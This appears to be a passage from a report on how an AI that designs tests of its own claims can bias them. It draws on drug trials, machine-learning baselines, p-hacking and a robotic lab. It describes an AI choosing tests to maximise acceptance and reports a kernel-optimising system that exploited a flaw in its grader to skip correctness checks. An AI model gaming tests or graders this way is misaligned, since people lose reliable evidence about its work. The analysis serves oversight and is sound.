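A judge who could commit in advance to any rule would promise to acquit unless the investigation left no doubt. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the prosecutor would then have to run a fully informative investigation. Bergemann, Gan and Li (2023), in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, call a punitive rule of this kind "shoot-the-agent" and find that it works badly when the receiver doesn't know which experiments are possible. If the best possible investigation leaves a 10% doubt, the judge acquits everyone. Any minimum standard carries some of this risk. A company that demands 90% when its best heat test gives 87% will reject every good mutant.

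Bergemann and colleagues look for the rule that does best in the worst case, when the receiver knows neither what the sender wants nor which experiments she can run. Judging each result on its merits can then lose the whole value of full information, as it did for the judge. The best rule is a quota. A company in the receiver's position decides beforehand to accept, say, 300 of the 1,000 claims, and uses the test only to choose which ones. The answerer can't get more claims accepted by weakening the test, so if it cares even slightly about the company's success, it will propose the best test available. An answerer that cares only about acceptance has no reason to prefer one test over another. The company also needs a good estimate of how many claims are true, because if only 100 are, a quota of 300 lets in at least 200 false ones.

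The company could also give each claim a research budget in proportion to its probability after the test. The prosecutor gains by choosing the test because the judge's decision changes when the probability of guilt reaches 50%, but a proportional budget has no such cutoff. The probabilities average 30% under any test, so the average budget is always 30% of the maximum, and the answerer can't increase it by choosing a particular test. This works better for early research than for deciding whether to build a production line.

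Companies can also require a test of their own, but it matters who decides which claims have to take it. *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Trials* (Su, Subramanian and Schoenebeck, 2021) analyses trials in which the sender designs the first stage and its outcome determines which fixed test comes next. If one of the fixed tests is uninformative, the sender does as well as if she faced no restriction. Suppose the company demands an industrial wash test only for claims that look doubtful after the answerer's screening. The answerer can design the screening so that the 300 true claims and 300 false ones look clear, and the other 400 false ones go to the wash. The wash test correctly rejects those 400, which the answerer had already given up on, but never checks the 300 false claims that look clear. To be of any use, the wash test has to apply to the claims that look clear as well.

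The company might ask the AI for a list of possible tests and choose one itself. In *Screening for Choice Sets*, Gan and Li (2026) study a sender who knows which experiments are feasible and can hide some of them. Under the best rule, the sender's payoff either matches what it would be if the receiver knew the full list, or stays the same over a range of lists, and within that range the sender gains nothing by hiding a good test. They assume that the receiver fully understands any experiment on the list, which isn't true of chemists who need the AI to explain how an assay works.

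### Where the comparison with an AI breaks down

An AI may not want its claims accepted in the way that a prosecutor wants convictions. But the mathematics requires only that it chooses tests that maximise acceptance, and training could instil that habit. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) shows that software can learn, through simulation, to design experiments around someone else's decision rule. The software needs to know only what the rule would decide for each set of simulated data. The method is meant to help experimenters whose data other people will use, but the same training could serve an AI that sought approval for its answers. The paper also proves that, under some non-Bayesian rules, more informative data can lead to worse decisions. The chemists therefore can't rely on an informative test to protect them if they judge its result by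 a crude rule of thumb.

The comparison is weakest on what the receiver knows about the test. The judge knows that the investigation flags 3/7 of the innocent, so she never does worse than she would with no evidence. Chemists who don't know that their parent batch is stale will overrate a pass. Suppose only half of the 600 claims that pass are true. A company that needs 70% of them to be true to break even may still accept them all and lose money. The model therefore understates the danger for a company that doesn't know its test's false-pass rate.

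Unlike a judge with a single case, the company can count how many claims pass. Suppose about 30% of such claims have held up in the past and 60% now pass. If the new claims are no better than the old ones, at least half of the passes must be false, and the chemists can see this without understanding the test. But a sudden rise in the pass rate could also mean that the AI has become better at designing enzymes.

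## Choosing the control: lessons from drug trials designed by their sponsors

A company that sells a drug usually pays for the trials that test it, and often designs them. It can choose the control treatment, the doses, the patients and the standard for success, then publish the results for doctors who may not know the rival drugs well enough to notice an unfair comparison. The usual argument for letting the company design the trial is that it knows its own drug better than anyone. An AI that tests its own answer is in much the same position, and thousands of drug trials provide evidence of how well the arrangement works.

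Drug companies are an imperfect comparison because they face pressures that an answerer does not face unless people create them. Regulators inspect the companies, patients can sue them, and rivals can run their own trials. A company that misleads a regulator will also need the same regulator's approval for its next drug. The record of drug companies may therefore understate the risk from an AI that strongly favours its claims passing, though it may overstate the risk from an AI that has no stake in the result.

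### How often the sponsor's drug wins

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-funded trials of drugs and medical devices with other trials. Company-funded trials were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60% of other trials found that a drug worked, about 76% of company-funded trials would. The reviewers rated the evidence for the first figure as moderate quality and the evidence for the second as low quality.

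Their search ended in February 2015, but the pattern seems to have lasted. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of 303 trials funded only by industry and 80% of 106 trials with mixed funding.

Cochrane's reviewers also looked for flaws that could explain the difference. Companies were no worse at randomising patients, following them up or reporting the planned outcomes. They were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. The reviewers concluded that the bias came from something the standard checks miss. Those checks mostly cover how carefully researchers ran a trial, and a carefully run trial can still have a control that almost any drug would beat.

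In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) studied trials in which makers of antipsychotics, drugs that treat schizophrenia, compared their own product with a rival's. The researchers replaced the drug names in the abstracts of 30 such trials with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B" and masked the doses. Two physicians who didn't know the sponsors then judged which drug had done better, and they picked the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30. As the title suggests, the winner of a given pairing tended to depend on which company sponsored the trial.

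The enzyme company could run the same check on an AI with little effort. It could ask the AI to test the claim that the mutant survives heat better than the parent and, in a separate session, the claim that the parent survives heat better than the mutant. If both claims pass, at least one of the tests is misleading, and the company can learn this without understanding either design.

Much of the slant in the abstracts of the antipsychotic trials probably came from what their writers chose to stress. A later analysis by some of the same researchers, *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* (2009), pooled 78 blinded trials with 13,558 participants. The team decided in advance to extract the change in a standard symptom score from each trial, whatever its abstract emphasised. On that measure, olanzapine beat risperidone and risperidone beat quetiapine,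 and leaving out the company-funded trials didn't change the results. Aripiprazole did worse than olanzapine in two trials sponsored by aripiprazole's own manufacturer.

Careful data extraction can't correct for a badly chosen dose. The team expected clozapine to do well, as it had in other studies, but in the pooled scores it beat only one minor drug. Most of the trials had used low doses of clozapine, five of them under about 210 mg a day. In the two trials that compared clozapine at average doses above 400 mg a day with risperidone, clozapine did 6.6 points better.

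### Ways to weaken the control

A sponsor can make a drug look better by comparing it with a poor treatment. *Analysis of Control Arm Quality in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Hilal, Sonbol and Prasad, 2019) reviewed the cancer drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2013 and mid-2018. For 16 of 96 drugs (17%), the trial behind the approval gave the control group something worse than the best treatment available. According to DocWire News, ten of the 16 trials used an inferior drug or ruled out combinations of drugs, and four left an active treatment off the list doctors could choose from. The other two gave patients a drug they had already taken, although repeating it doesn't help.

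Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Use of suboptimal control arms in randomized clinical trials*, found a similar share in China. In 60 of 453 late-stage cancer trials (13%), existing treatment guidelines didn't recommend the control or ranked another treatment above it. Those 60 trials involved about 18,600 patients. In one trial on breast cancers that carry the protein HER2, the control group received a chemotherapy drug and a placebo, although the guideline preferred drugs that attack HER2. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* (2026), a review of prostate cancer drugs, similarly judges placebo an inappropriate control in trials that tested abiraterone and enzalutamide before chemotherapy.

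A good drug can also make a weak control if patients take the wrong dose. Studies in the mid-1990s indicated that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more movement problems without treating the illness any better. Heres and colleagues found that rival companies still allowed up to 10 or 12 mg in later trials, while risperidone's own manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg. Too low a dose makes a control look less effective, and several trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, which excluded its most effective dose of 20 mg. Doctors also have to raise the dose of risperidone gradually but can start olanzapine at full strength, which alone can put olanzapine ahead in a short trial.

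The choice of patients can affect a trial's result as much as the dose. Risperidone had been in use for more than five years when newer drugs were tested against it, so some of the patients who enrolled may already have tried it without success. Suppose two drugs each help half of all patients, and a patient's response to one doesn't predict their response to the other. If 30% of those who enrol have already failed on the old drug, it will help only 35% of the patients who receive it, while the new drug will still help 50%. Heres and colleagues note that trial reports seldom state whether the researchers excluded such patients.

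Independent researchers can also end up with lopsided groups. CATIE was a large publicly funded comparison of antipsychotics in the United States. According to MDedge's *CATIE's surprises*, 22% of its patients were taking olanzapine when they enrolled, and nearly a quarter of these stayed on it. Nobody assigned to ziprasidone had been taking it, so everyone in that group had to start a new drug, and switching can itself cause side effects.

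A run-in period is a stretch of treatment before the comparison begins. Suppose an old drug and a new drug each help half of all patients. If everybody first takes the new drug for a month and only those who improve enter the trial, the new drug will help nearly everyone in its group, while the old drug will help half of its group.

Heres and colleagues describe a related design, in which patients took one of two drugs for up to eight weeks and only those who responded continued for up to a year. Because everyone in the second phase has already responded to their drug, the two drugs may look equally good there even if one helps 60 patients in 100 and the other helps 30. The design is sensible for studying relapse, but it is a poor way to find out which drug helps more people.

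### A wide margin, worked through

Non-inferiority trials test only whether a new drug is not much worse than an old one. The largest shortfall that researchers will accept is called the margin. Such a trial can be reasonable, since a slightly weaker drug may be safer or cheaper. But if the margin is wide, a new drug can pass even when it is considerably worse than a good control.

Heres and colleagues object to trials that accepted a new drug if it produced just over 60% of the improvement seen on the old one. Suppose patients on the old drug improve by 20 points on a symptom scale, but would have improved by 10 on a placebo. A new drug could then be accepted with an improvement of just over 12 points, which is little more than 2 points better than the placebo, while the old drug is 10 points better.

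The new drug passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference between the drugs (new minus old) lies above minus 8. If individual improvements have a standard deviation of 20 points and each group has *n* patients, then

standard error = 20 × √(2/n)

the drug passes if: observed difference > −margin + 1.96 × standard error

With 300 patients in each group, the standard error is 1.63. With a margin of 8, the new drug passes if it is less than 4.8 points behind, but with a margin of 3, it would have to be at least 0.2 points ahead.

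| True state of the new drug | Benefit over placebo | Chance of passing, margin 8 | Chance of passing, margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as the old drug | 10 points | 99.8% | 45% |
| 2 points worse | 8 points | 96% | 9% |
| 4 points worse | 6 points | 69% | 0.5% |
| 8 points worse | 2 points | 2.5% | under 0.1% |

The wide margin is statistically valid for the claim that the new drug is less than 8 points worse than the old one, because the false-pass rate for that claim is at most 2.5%. But a doctor who reads that the new drug is "non-inferior" may well take it to be as good as the old one, and a drug that has lost 40% of the benefit passes 69% of the time. In Mayo's terms, the trial severely tests the claim that the new drug is less than 8 points worse, but it hardly tests the stronger claim that the drug is as good.

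To give an equally good drug a 90% chance of passing, a trial needs about 130 patients per group with a margin of 8 points and about 930 with a margin of 3, so a sponsor can have an honest financial reason to choose the wider margin. But the losses can accumulate. If a drug that is 4 points worse becomes the control in the next trial, a second drug that is 4 points worse than that control will keep only 2 points of the original drug's 10-point benefit.

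Non-inferiority trials rarely fail. Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015), in *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, took a random half of the trials published in 2011 and found 319 that compared two treatments directly in at least 100 patients. Of these, industry funded 57 non-inferiority or equivalence trials, and 55 of those favoured the new treatment.

That may be due more to the trial design than to the sponsors. In a reply titled *Noninferiority is (too) common in noninferiority trials*, Soonawala, Dekkers and colleagues (2016) reported that 83% of 175 earlier comparisons had favoured the new treatment, with no important difference between funders. More recently, *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials* reported the same outcome in 82% of 88 trials. An AI that had merely learned which kinds of test tend to succeed could easily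 come to prefer noninferiority trials.

### Promising drugs or favourable designs

Across all types of design, a little over 80% of the industry trials that Flacco and colleagues examined favoured the experimental treatment, compared with 59% of trials with only nonprofit funding. The researchers suggest that companies may run better trials, test more promising drugs, choose designs that favour their products or leave their failures unpublished. Flacco and colleagues don't think anyone can yet determine how much each explanation contributes, though other evidence narrows the possibilities.

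A company that drops its weak drugs after early tests should win most of its later trials. This could explain many wins over placebo, but it can't easily explain why the ranking of two antipsychotics reverses when the sponsor changes. *Factors Associated with Results and Conclusions of Trials of Thiazolidinediones* found a similar pattern for a class of diabetes drugs, with less favourable results when a competitor had sponsored the trial.

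Even if sponsors pick promising drugs, a pass adds little when nearly every trial passes, as with the chemists' weak heat test. With 55 passes out of 57, a pass can raise the probability that a drug meets the standard by a factor of at most 57/55, or 1.04. If 70% of the new drugs met the standard, a pass would raise the probability to at most 73%. If 95% of them did, doctors could already have been confident before the trial. If some failures went unpublished, the true pass rate would be lower and a pass could mean more. The 1.04 limit also leaves out what doctors can learn from the size of the measured effect.

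Company trials are better conducted, and regulators give companies strong reasons to keep them that way. In Flacco and colleagues' sample, 86% of industry trials appeared in a public registry, compared with 74% of nonprofit ones, and the industry trials were larger. Size had no clear association with favourable results once Flacco and colleagues had allowed for funding and type of design, although larger trials are more likely to detect a real benefit and so might be expected to produce favourable results more often.

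There is little direct evidence that weak controls make trials more likely to succeed. Among the Chinese cancer trials with published results that Zhang and colleagues examined, all 12 with a suboptimal control succeeded, compared with 78 of the other 93 (84%). Twelve trials are too few to tell whether the control made a difference, because 12 successes out of 12 are consistent with any true success rate above about 74%. Heres and colleagues concede that only repeating a trial without the suspected flaw could show whether the flaw mattered. They also considered most of the problems subtle and saw no attempt to mislead.

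Company-funded studies don't always find larger effects. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports that in animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, independent researchers found larger benefits than industry did. The industry studies still drew favourable conclusions more often, in 18 of 19 cases compared with 21 of 28. Cochrane's reviewers likewise found that results and conclusions agreed less often in company trials. A reader can correct for a slanted summary by checking the numbers behind it, but can't correct for a control that was too weak from the start.

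### What regulators do about design

Regulators can influence a trial's design before the trial starts. A company can ask the FDA to review the protocol of a major trial and agree to it in advance. ICH E10, an international guideline from 2000, covers the choice of control group. In Germany, the committee that decides whether a new drug improves on existing treatment names the control it wants to see. In guidance issued in November 2021, China's regulator asked companies to consider whether a control reflects the best current treatment. Friends of Cancer Research's *Multi Regional Clinical Trials Addressing Standard of Care Variability*, from a working group that included FDA experts, similarly advises against controls inferior to treatments with a demonstrated benefit.

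There is little evidence that such measures work. The FDA approved all 16 of the drugs with weak controls that Hilal and colleagues counted. In China, the share of trials with a suboptimal control reached 20% in 2021, the highest of the six years that Zhang and colleagues studied, but their data end only weeks after the new guidance appeared. They found weak controls in 8% of international trials, compared with 20% of trials that recruited only in China. Perhaps a company that has to satisfy several regulators must meet the strictest standard. But Zhang and colleagues also gave multinational trials extra ways to qualify, such as FDA approval of the control, so the scoring may explain part of the gap.

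Regulators also accept trials with no control group, often because patients with a serious disease have few other options. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports that the share of US cancer drug approvals based on such trials rose from 12.9% in 2006–2010 to 37.2% in 2021–2025. Randomised trials often lack a demanding control too. According to the limbic, a medical news site, Heidelberg University researchers found that only 24% of the randomised trials behind drugs' first approved uses compared the new drug with an active treatment.

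Heres and colleagues suggest a remedy that doesn't require a regulator. A sponsor could ask the manufacturer of the control drug to propose its dose and how quickly doctors should raise it, because that company knows the drug best and wants it to do well. But joint trials between rivals are rare. Flacco and colleagues found only three among 319 in which two companies each supported their own drug. The enzyme company could easily copy the idea by asking whoever developed the parent enzyme to prepare the control batch and say how to store it.

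### Weak baselines in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers call the control a baseline, meaning the existing method that a new one has to beat. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, examined attempts to speed up fluid simulations. The equations for a flowing fluid usually have no exact solution that anyone can write down, so programs approximate one on a grid. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to produce an answer faster.

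McGreivy and Hakim set two rules for a fair comparison. The first is to compare speeds at equal accuracy, or accuracy at equal speed. Suppose a standard program takes 100 seconds to get within 0.01% of the right answer, and a neural network gets within 1% in one second. The network appears 100 times faster, but if the standard program can get within 1% in half a second on a coarser grid, the network is half as fast at that accuracy. The second rule is to use an efficient standard method as the baseline, because a poor choice can be orders of magnitude slower than the best one.

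They found 82 articles that compared a machine-learning method with a standard one on speed or a similar measure, and 76 of these claimed that machine learning did better. By their count, 60 of the 76 (79%) had broken at least one rule. The articles with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains. Three articles compared the new method with a weak baseline in the abstract and with a stronger one in the results or an appendix, much as the antipsychotic abstracts stressed the sponsor's best numbers.

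McGreivy and Hakim also reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. In nine of the ten, the new baseline was at least 100 times faster than the original, and in seven it beat the machine-learning method. The ten don't represent the whole field, because McGreivy and Hakim concentrated on highly cited articles about fairly simple problems. The 79% depends partly on their judgement of which standard methods count as efficient, though they gave articles the benefit of the doubt when unsure. The count covers work from before mid-2024.

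Changing only the baseline in these reruns reversed most of the results, which is the kind of direct evidence that is mostly missing for drugs. The reruns don't show why the original researchers chose weak baselines. McGreivy and Hakim point out that picking the right algorithm for an equation takes expertise and effort, so many of the choices may have been honest mistakes.

Trying a stronger baseline is also far easier than running a new drug trial, which needs new patients and often years of work. But the pair could spot the problem only because they knew the standard methods well. People who ask an AI for a faster program probably know those methods less well than the AI does, so they should ask a specialist in them to choose and tune the baseline.

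## Choosing what counts as success

A false claim can pass even against a fair control if the success criterion is poor. Someone has to decide what to measure, what threshold counts as a pass and who interprets the measurement. In the enzyme example, where the mutant and parent both keep 40% of their activity after heating, a poor choice on any of these can let the false claim pass.

The AI might propose measuring the temperature at which each enzyme unfolds, because that is quick and needs very little material. But a mutant can unfold at a higher temperature than its parent and still lose its activity just as fast, for example because its molecules clump together. The mutant would then pass the test because its unfolding temperature really is higher, even though that doesn't help the company.

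Suppose the chemists measure activity directly, and the measured difference between the two enzymes has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the mutant only has to score higher, the false claim passes half the time. If it has to score at least 10 points higher, the false claim passes about 2% of the time, while a mutant that really kept 60% of its activity would still pass 98% of the time. The company can set this threshold without the AI, because it depends on how much heat resistance the product needs, not on how the protein folds.

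Who interprets a measurement can matter even when the readings look simple. Many assays measure an enzyme's activity by how dark a liquid becomes. Clumps of damaged enzyme make the liquid cloudy, which also blocks light, so a mutant that clumps more than its parent can appear more active. A chemist who looks at the tube may see the cloudiness, but software that receives only the numbers will not detect it.

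### Measuring a stand-in

A surrogate outcome is something researchers measure in place of the outcome they care about, usually because it is quicker or cheaper. Doctors knew that people with many extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress these extra beats, so they seemed likely to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this by counting deaths. It randomised only patients whose extra heartbeats one of the drugs could suppress, so by the surrogate measure the treatment had already worked for all of them. In the final results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%) (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). In the preliminary results, deaths from disturbed heart rhythm were 3.6 times as common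 on the drugs (Pratt and Moye, *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*).

More recordings of the patients' heartbeats would not have revealed this. They would only have strengthened doctors' correct belief that the drugs suppressed extra beats.

The enzyme company can calculate how reliable a surrogate is if it knows how often the surrogate gives the wrong result. Suppose 300 of the AI's 1,000 claims are true, and the unfolding temperature rises in 90% of the true cases and 40% of the false ones. Then 270 true claims and 280 false ones pass, so a claim that passes has only a 49% probability of being true. That may still be good enough for choosing which 550 mutants to test in an industrial wash.

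The company could estimate the 40% from old mutants on which it had run both tests. But that figure may be too low for new mutants if the AI searched for a high unfolding temperature, because such a search tends to find the unusual proteins that unfold late but still stop working.

### Switching the outcome

Researchers can also choose a sensible outcome and then report a different one. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared clinical trials in five leading medical journals with the plans their researchers had filed beforehand. According to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, the project covered 67 trials published between October 2015 and January 2016. The published articles left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without disclosing that they were new, an average of more than five of each per trial. Goldacre's team judged 58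 of the trials to be misreported and set out to get a correction letter published about each.

All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a set of reporting standards under which authors should disclose and explain any change of outcome, but this didn't ensure that authors followed the standards. The counts don't distinguish a trial's main outcome from its minor ones, so they can't show how many of the trials' main conclusions would have changed.

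An undisclosed switch of outcome makes a false claim more likely to pass. Suppose the chemists measure ten independent properties of the mutant, and each has a 5% chance of looking better than the parent's by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the AI may call any of the ten a success, about 281 of the 700 false claims will pass. Even if all 300 true claims pass too, a claim that passes has only about a 52% probability of being true. Chemists who see only the chosen outcome, and assume a 5% false-pass rate, will be far more confident than that. If the chosen outcome has nothing to do with heat, a pass isn't evidence for the original claim at all.

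### The A-Lab

All three decisions mattered in a dispute over the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days.

The researchers gave the lab a list of compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. Models trained on published recipes proposed ingredients and a temperature, then robots mixed the powders, baked them for four hours and scanned the product with X-rays. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, so the pattern of peaks helps identify it. One program estimated which compounds were in the sample. Another used Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystals until the calculated pattern matches the measured one. If the target seemed to make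 up more than half of the sample, the lab counted the recipe as a success. Otherwise, it tried another recipe. People analysed the pattern manually when the automated fit was poor.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. They looked at 43 claimed materials, the 41 plus two that had needed human help. In seven cases, the claimed material made up less than half of the sample. They found at least one serious error in the analysis of 35 of the other 36.

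| Problem | Materials affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The model fitted the X-ray pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit was not the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence that the metals were in the predicted order | 24 |
| The compound was already known | 3 |

Most of the problems came from how the metal atoms were arranged. In an ordered crystal, each kind of metal atom has its own positions, while in a disordered one, different metals share positions at random. The calculations predicted only ordered crystals. For 24 of the materials, Leeman and colleagues thought the lab had more likely made a disordered version that chemists already knew.

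One target was an oxide with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom, and the metals were predicted to be ordered. An ordered structure should have produced an extra peak at about 21 degrees in the X-ray pattern, but there was none. Szymanski's team fitted the data with a structure in which the metals were mixed at random, which matched a family of magnesium–nickel oxides that chemists had studied for years. The experiment had produced evidence against the predicted structure, but the analysis replaced that structure with one that fitted.

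For some other targets, the X-rays could hardly have exposed a mistake. Five were compounds of lead and antimony with a third metal, such as tin. The ordered and disordered versions of the tin compound have nearly identical patterns, because tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally. A good match is therefore about as likely with either version (a likelihood ratio close to 1), and a more skilled reader would not have helped. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone claiming a new material must also check whether known compounds could explain the data, because looking only for a match with the target is a positive test strategy.

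For their own analysis, they had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, which lowered its quality, and they don't claim that their fits are definitive.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, had already replied to an earlier version of the criticism in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he provided more data, which he said confirmed the lab's results. He accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a fair defence of the robots and the recipes, but it doesn't support the claim that the materials were new.

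A 2026 correction upheld 36 of 40 claimed successes and found the other four inconclusive, according to the review *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). The team also dropped one target it had originally counted as a success, leaving 36 successes out of 57 targets. The amended paper, now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, no longer has "novel" in its title. It defines a new material as one missing from the training data of the lab's recipe models, and acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many targets. It also states prominently that a partly disordered version of a target counts as a success, a rule that the original gave only in its methods.

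Much of the gap between 36 successes and none therefore comes from the definition of success. Szymanski and colleagues can count a disordered version of a known oxide as a success, while their critics can count it as a failed discovery. The two groups also disagree about some of the identifications. The A-Lab's team reanalysed the patterns by hand and found that in all 36 cases, only a model that included the target fitted satisfactorily, but the team was checking its own claims.

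The clearest mistake was the choice of who interpreted the data. The lab's software judged whether its own recipes had worked, and neither the software nor the people who handled the poor fits searched thoroughly enough for known alternatives. Relying on X-rays was also a mistake wherever they couldn't distinguish two versions of a compound. The threshold mattered less to the dispute, although Leeman and colleagues point out that chemists normally want a much purer sample before claiming a new material.

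Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, show how much the definition of success matters. They tried to make 34 predicted compounds by melting the ingredients together, and counted a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Three met this standard. If they had also counted known compounds and disordered versions, they could have claimed as many as 16. These numbers are of little use for judging how well the A-Lab performed, because its compounds and method were different.

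Di Gianluca's team also had trouble telling which compounds were new. One of their targets was already in a standard database of known crystals, although the Materials Project, a large database of calculated compounds, labelled it "theoretical". The A-Lab's researchers had used that label to start their own search for targets, then checked the candidates against text-mined papers and a handbook.

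### Gains from a faulty score

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to speed up CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The company reported that the system had improved 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times and speed-ups of 50 times or more on some. Outsiders who tried to verify the speed-ups were unable to.

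*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the check for correct results in a number of cases. A program can run very fast if it doesn't have to produce the right answer. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the system had in effect "marked its own homework" (Clark 2025, *Import AI 401*).

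Speed was the right thing to measure, and a correct but faster program would have been a real success. The weak point was the automatic judge. The system produced many candidates and kept those with the best scores, so it could cheat without intending to. If one candidate in 1,000 happens to exploit a flaw in the judge, a search through 5,000 has a 99% chance of including at least one, and the search will keep it if skipping the work gives it the best score. Similarly, an AI that tried thousands of mutants and kept those with the darkest liquid could end up with the ones that clump.

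A very large gain should therefore prompt a check of the score. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, a later paper from Sakana AI, introduced a stricter benchmark that tests programs under more varied conditions. Running the winning programs through a separate checker that the search has never used would also help, since a program selected for exploiting one checker's flaw is less likely to get past another.

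### Changing a criterion openly

Researchers sometimes ought to change a criterion after the data arrive. If the chemists discover that cloudy liquid is inflating their readings, they shouldn't keep using those readings just because the plan said so. But they should ask whether they would have made the same change if the result had gone the other way. They would pass that test if they removed the clumps from every tube before measuring it, but not if they did so only for the parent's tubes.

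CAST changed its plan openly after its first results. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the trial continued as CAST-II with a third drug, moricizine. The organisers changed the entry rules to recruit patients more likely to have serious rhythm disturbances, and narrowed enrolment to 4 to 90 days after the heart attack. The new name and the published changes let readers distinguish the two stages.

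The chemists could similarly report the results on the original and new criteria side by side, with the date of the change and the reason for it. They could also name whoever made the change and say whether that person already knew which enzyme was ahead. If the AI proposed the change, a person who hasn't seen the results should decide whether to accept it.

When someone chooses a criterion after seeing the data, a pass is best treated as a new claim, which the chemists can test on fresh samples. In the example with ten properties, a claim that passed had a 52% probability of being true. The chemists could now commit to the one property that looked good and measure it again, using a test that 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones pass. A second pass would raise the probability to about 94%, provided the new samples don't share a flaw with the old ones.

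## Choosing the analysis and the results to report: evidence from human researchers

Even with a fair control and a sensible success criterion, somebody has to turn the readings into a result and decide which results to report. The chemists may have to decide whether to count a tube with an oddly low reading, whether to adjust for the day they heated each tube, and whether to run ten more tubes if the first ten are inconclusive. Psychologists call such defensible choices researcher degrees of freedom. Trying several analyses and reporting one that reaches statistical significance is called p-hacking. Psychologists and social scientists have measured how much harm these choices do when people make them, including people who don't intend to mislead.

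### Four small choices

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated a researcher with some freedom in the analysis. For each kind of freedom, they generated 15,000 random datasets in which the treatment had no effect, ran several analyses on each, and counted how often at least one gave a p-value below 0.05.

| What the researcher can choose | Sets with a false positive |
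|---|---|
| Which of two related measures to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 observations per group to the first 20 | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Which of three treatment groups to compare | 12.6% |
| The first two choices together | 14.4% |
| The first three together | 30.9% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

Lowering the significance threshold to 0.01 helps, but not enough. With all four choices open, 21.5% of the sets still gave a p-value below 0.01, when only 1% should have.

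If the answerer had the same freedom, about 425 of its 700 false claims about mutations would pass. Even if all 300 true claims passed too, only 41% of the claims that passed would be true. With one analysis fixed in advance, 90% would be true.

Simmons and colleagues think 61% may be too low, because their simulation left out other common choices, such as which data to discard. In about 30 psychology articles that measured reaction times, they found cut-offs for a "too slow" response ranging from one second to five. None of these cut-offs is wrong, so a researcher can justify any of them. But the 61% applies to a researcher who uses all four freedoms to the full. The simulation doesn't measure how many researchers do this or how many of their hypotheses are true, so it can't show that false positives are common in psychology. Many later articles nevertheless cited Simmons and colleagues'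 paper as a sign that they are, according to Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022).

Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment to support a claim that couldn't be true. Twenty students listened either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental track, then gave their date of birth and their father's age. After the researchers adjusted for father's age, the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040).

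All the numbers were genuine, and the write-up met the reporting standards of the time. It left out that 34 students had taken part, some of whom had heard a children's song, and that the researchers had checked for significance after roughly every ten students. They had also asked ten other questions, including what the square root of 100 is. Without the adjustment for father's age, the difference was smaller and not significant (p = 0.33).

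### Why the errors add up

If a claim is false and a test has a 5% chance of passing it, the test correctly fails it with probability 0.95. If the chemists run *k* independent tests, all of them fail the claim with probability 0.95 multiplied by itself *k* times, so

chance of at least one false positive = 1 − 0.95ᵏ

This is 23% for five tests and 64% for 20. It passes one half at the fourteenth test.

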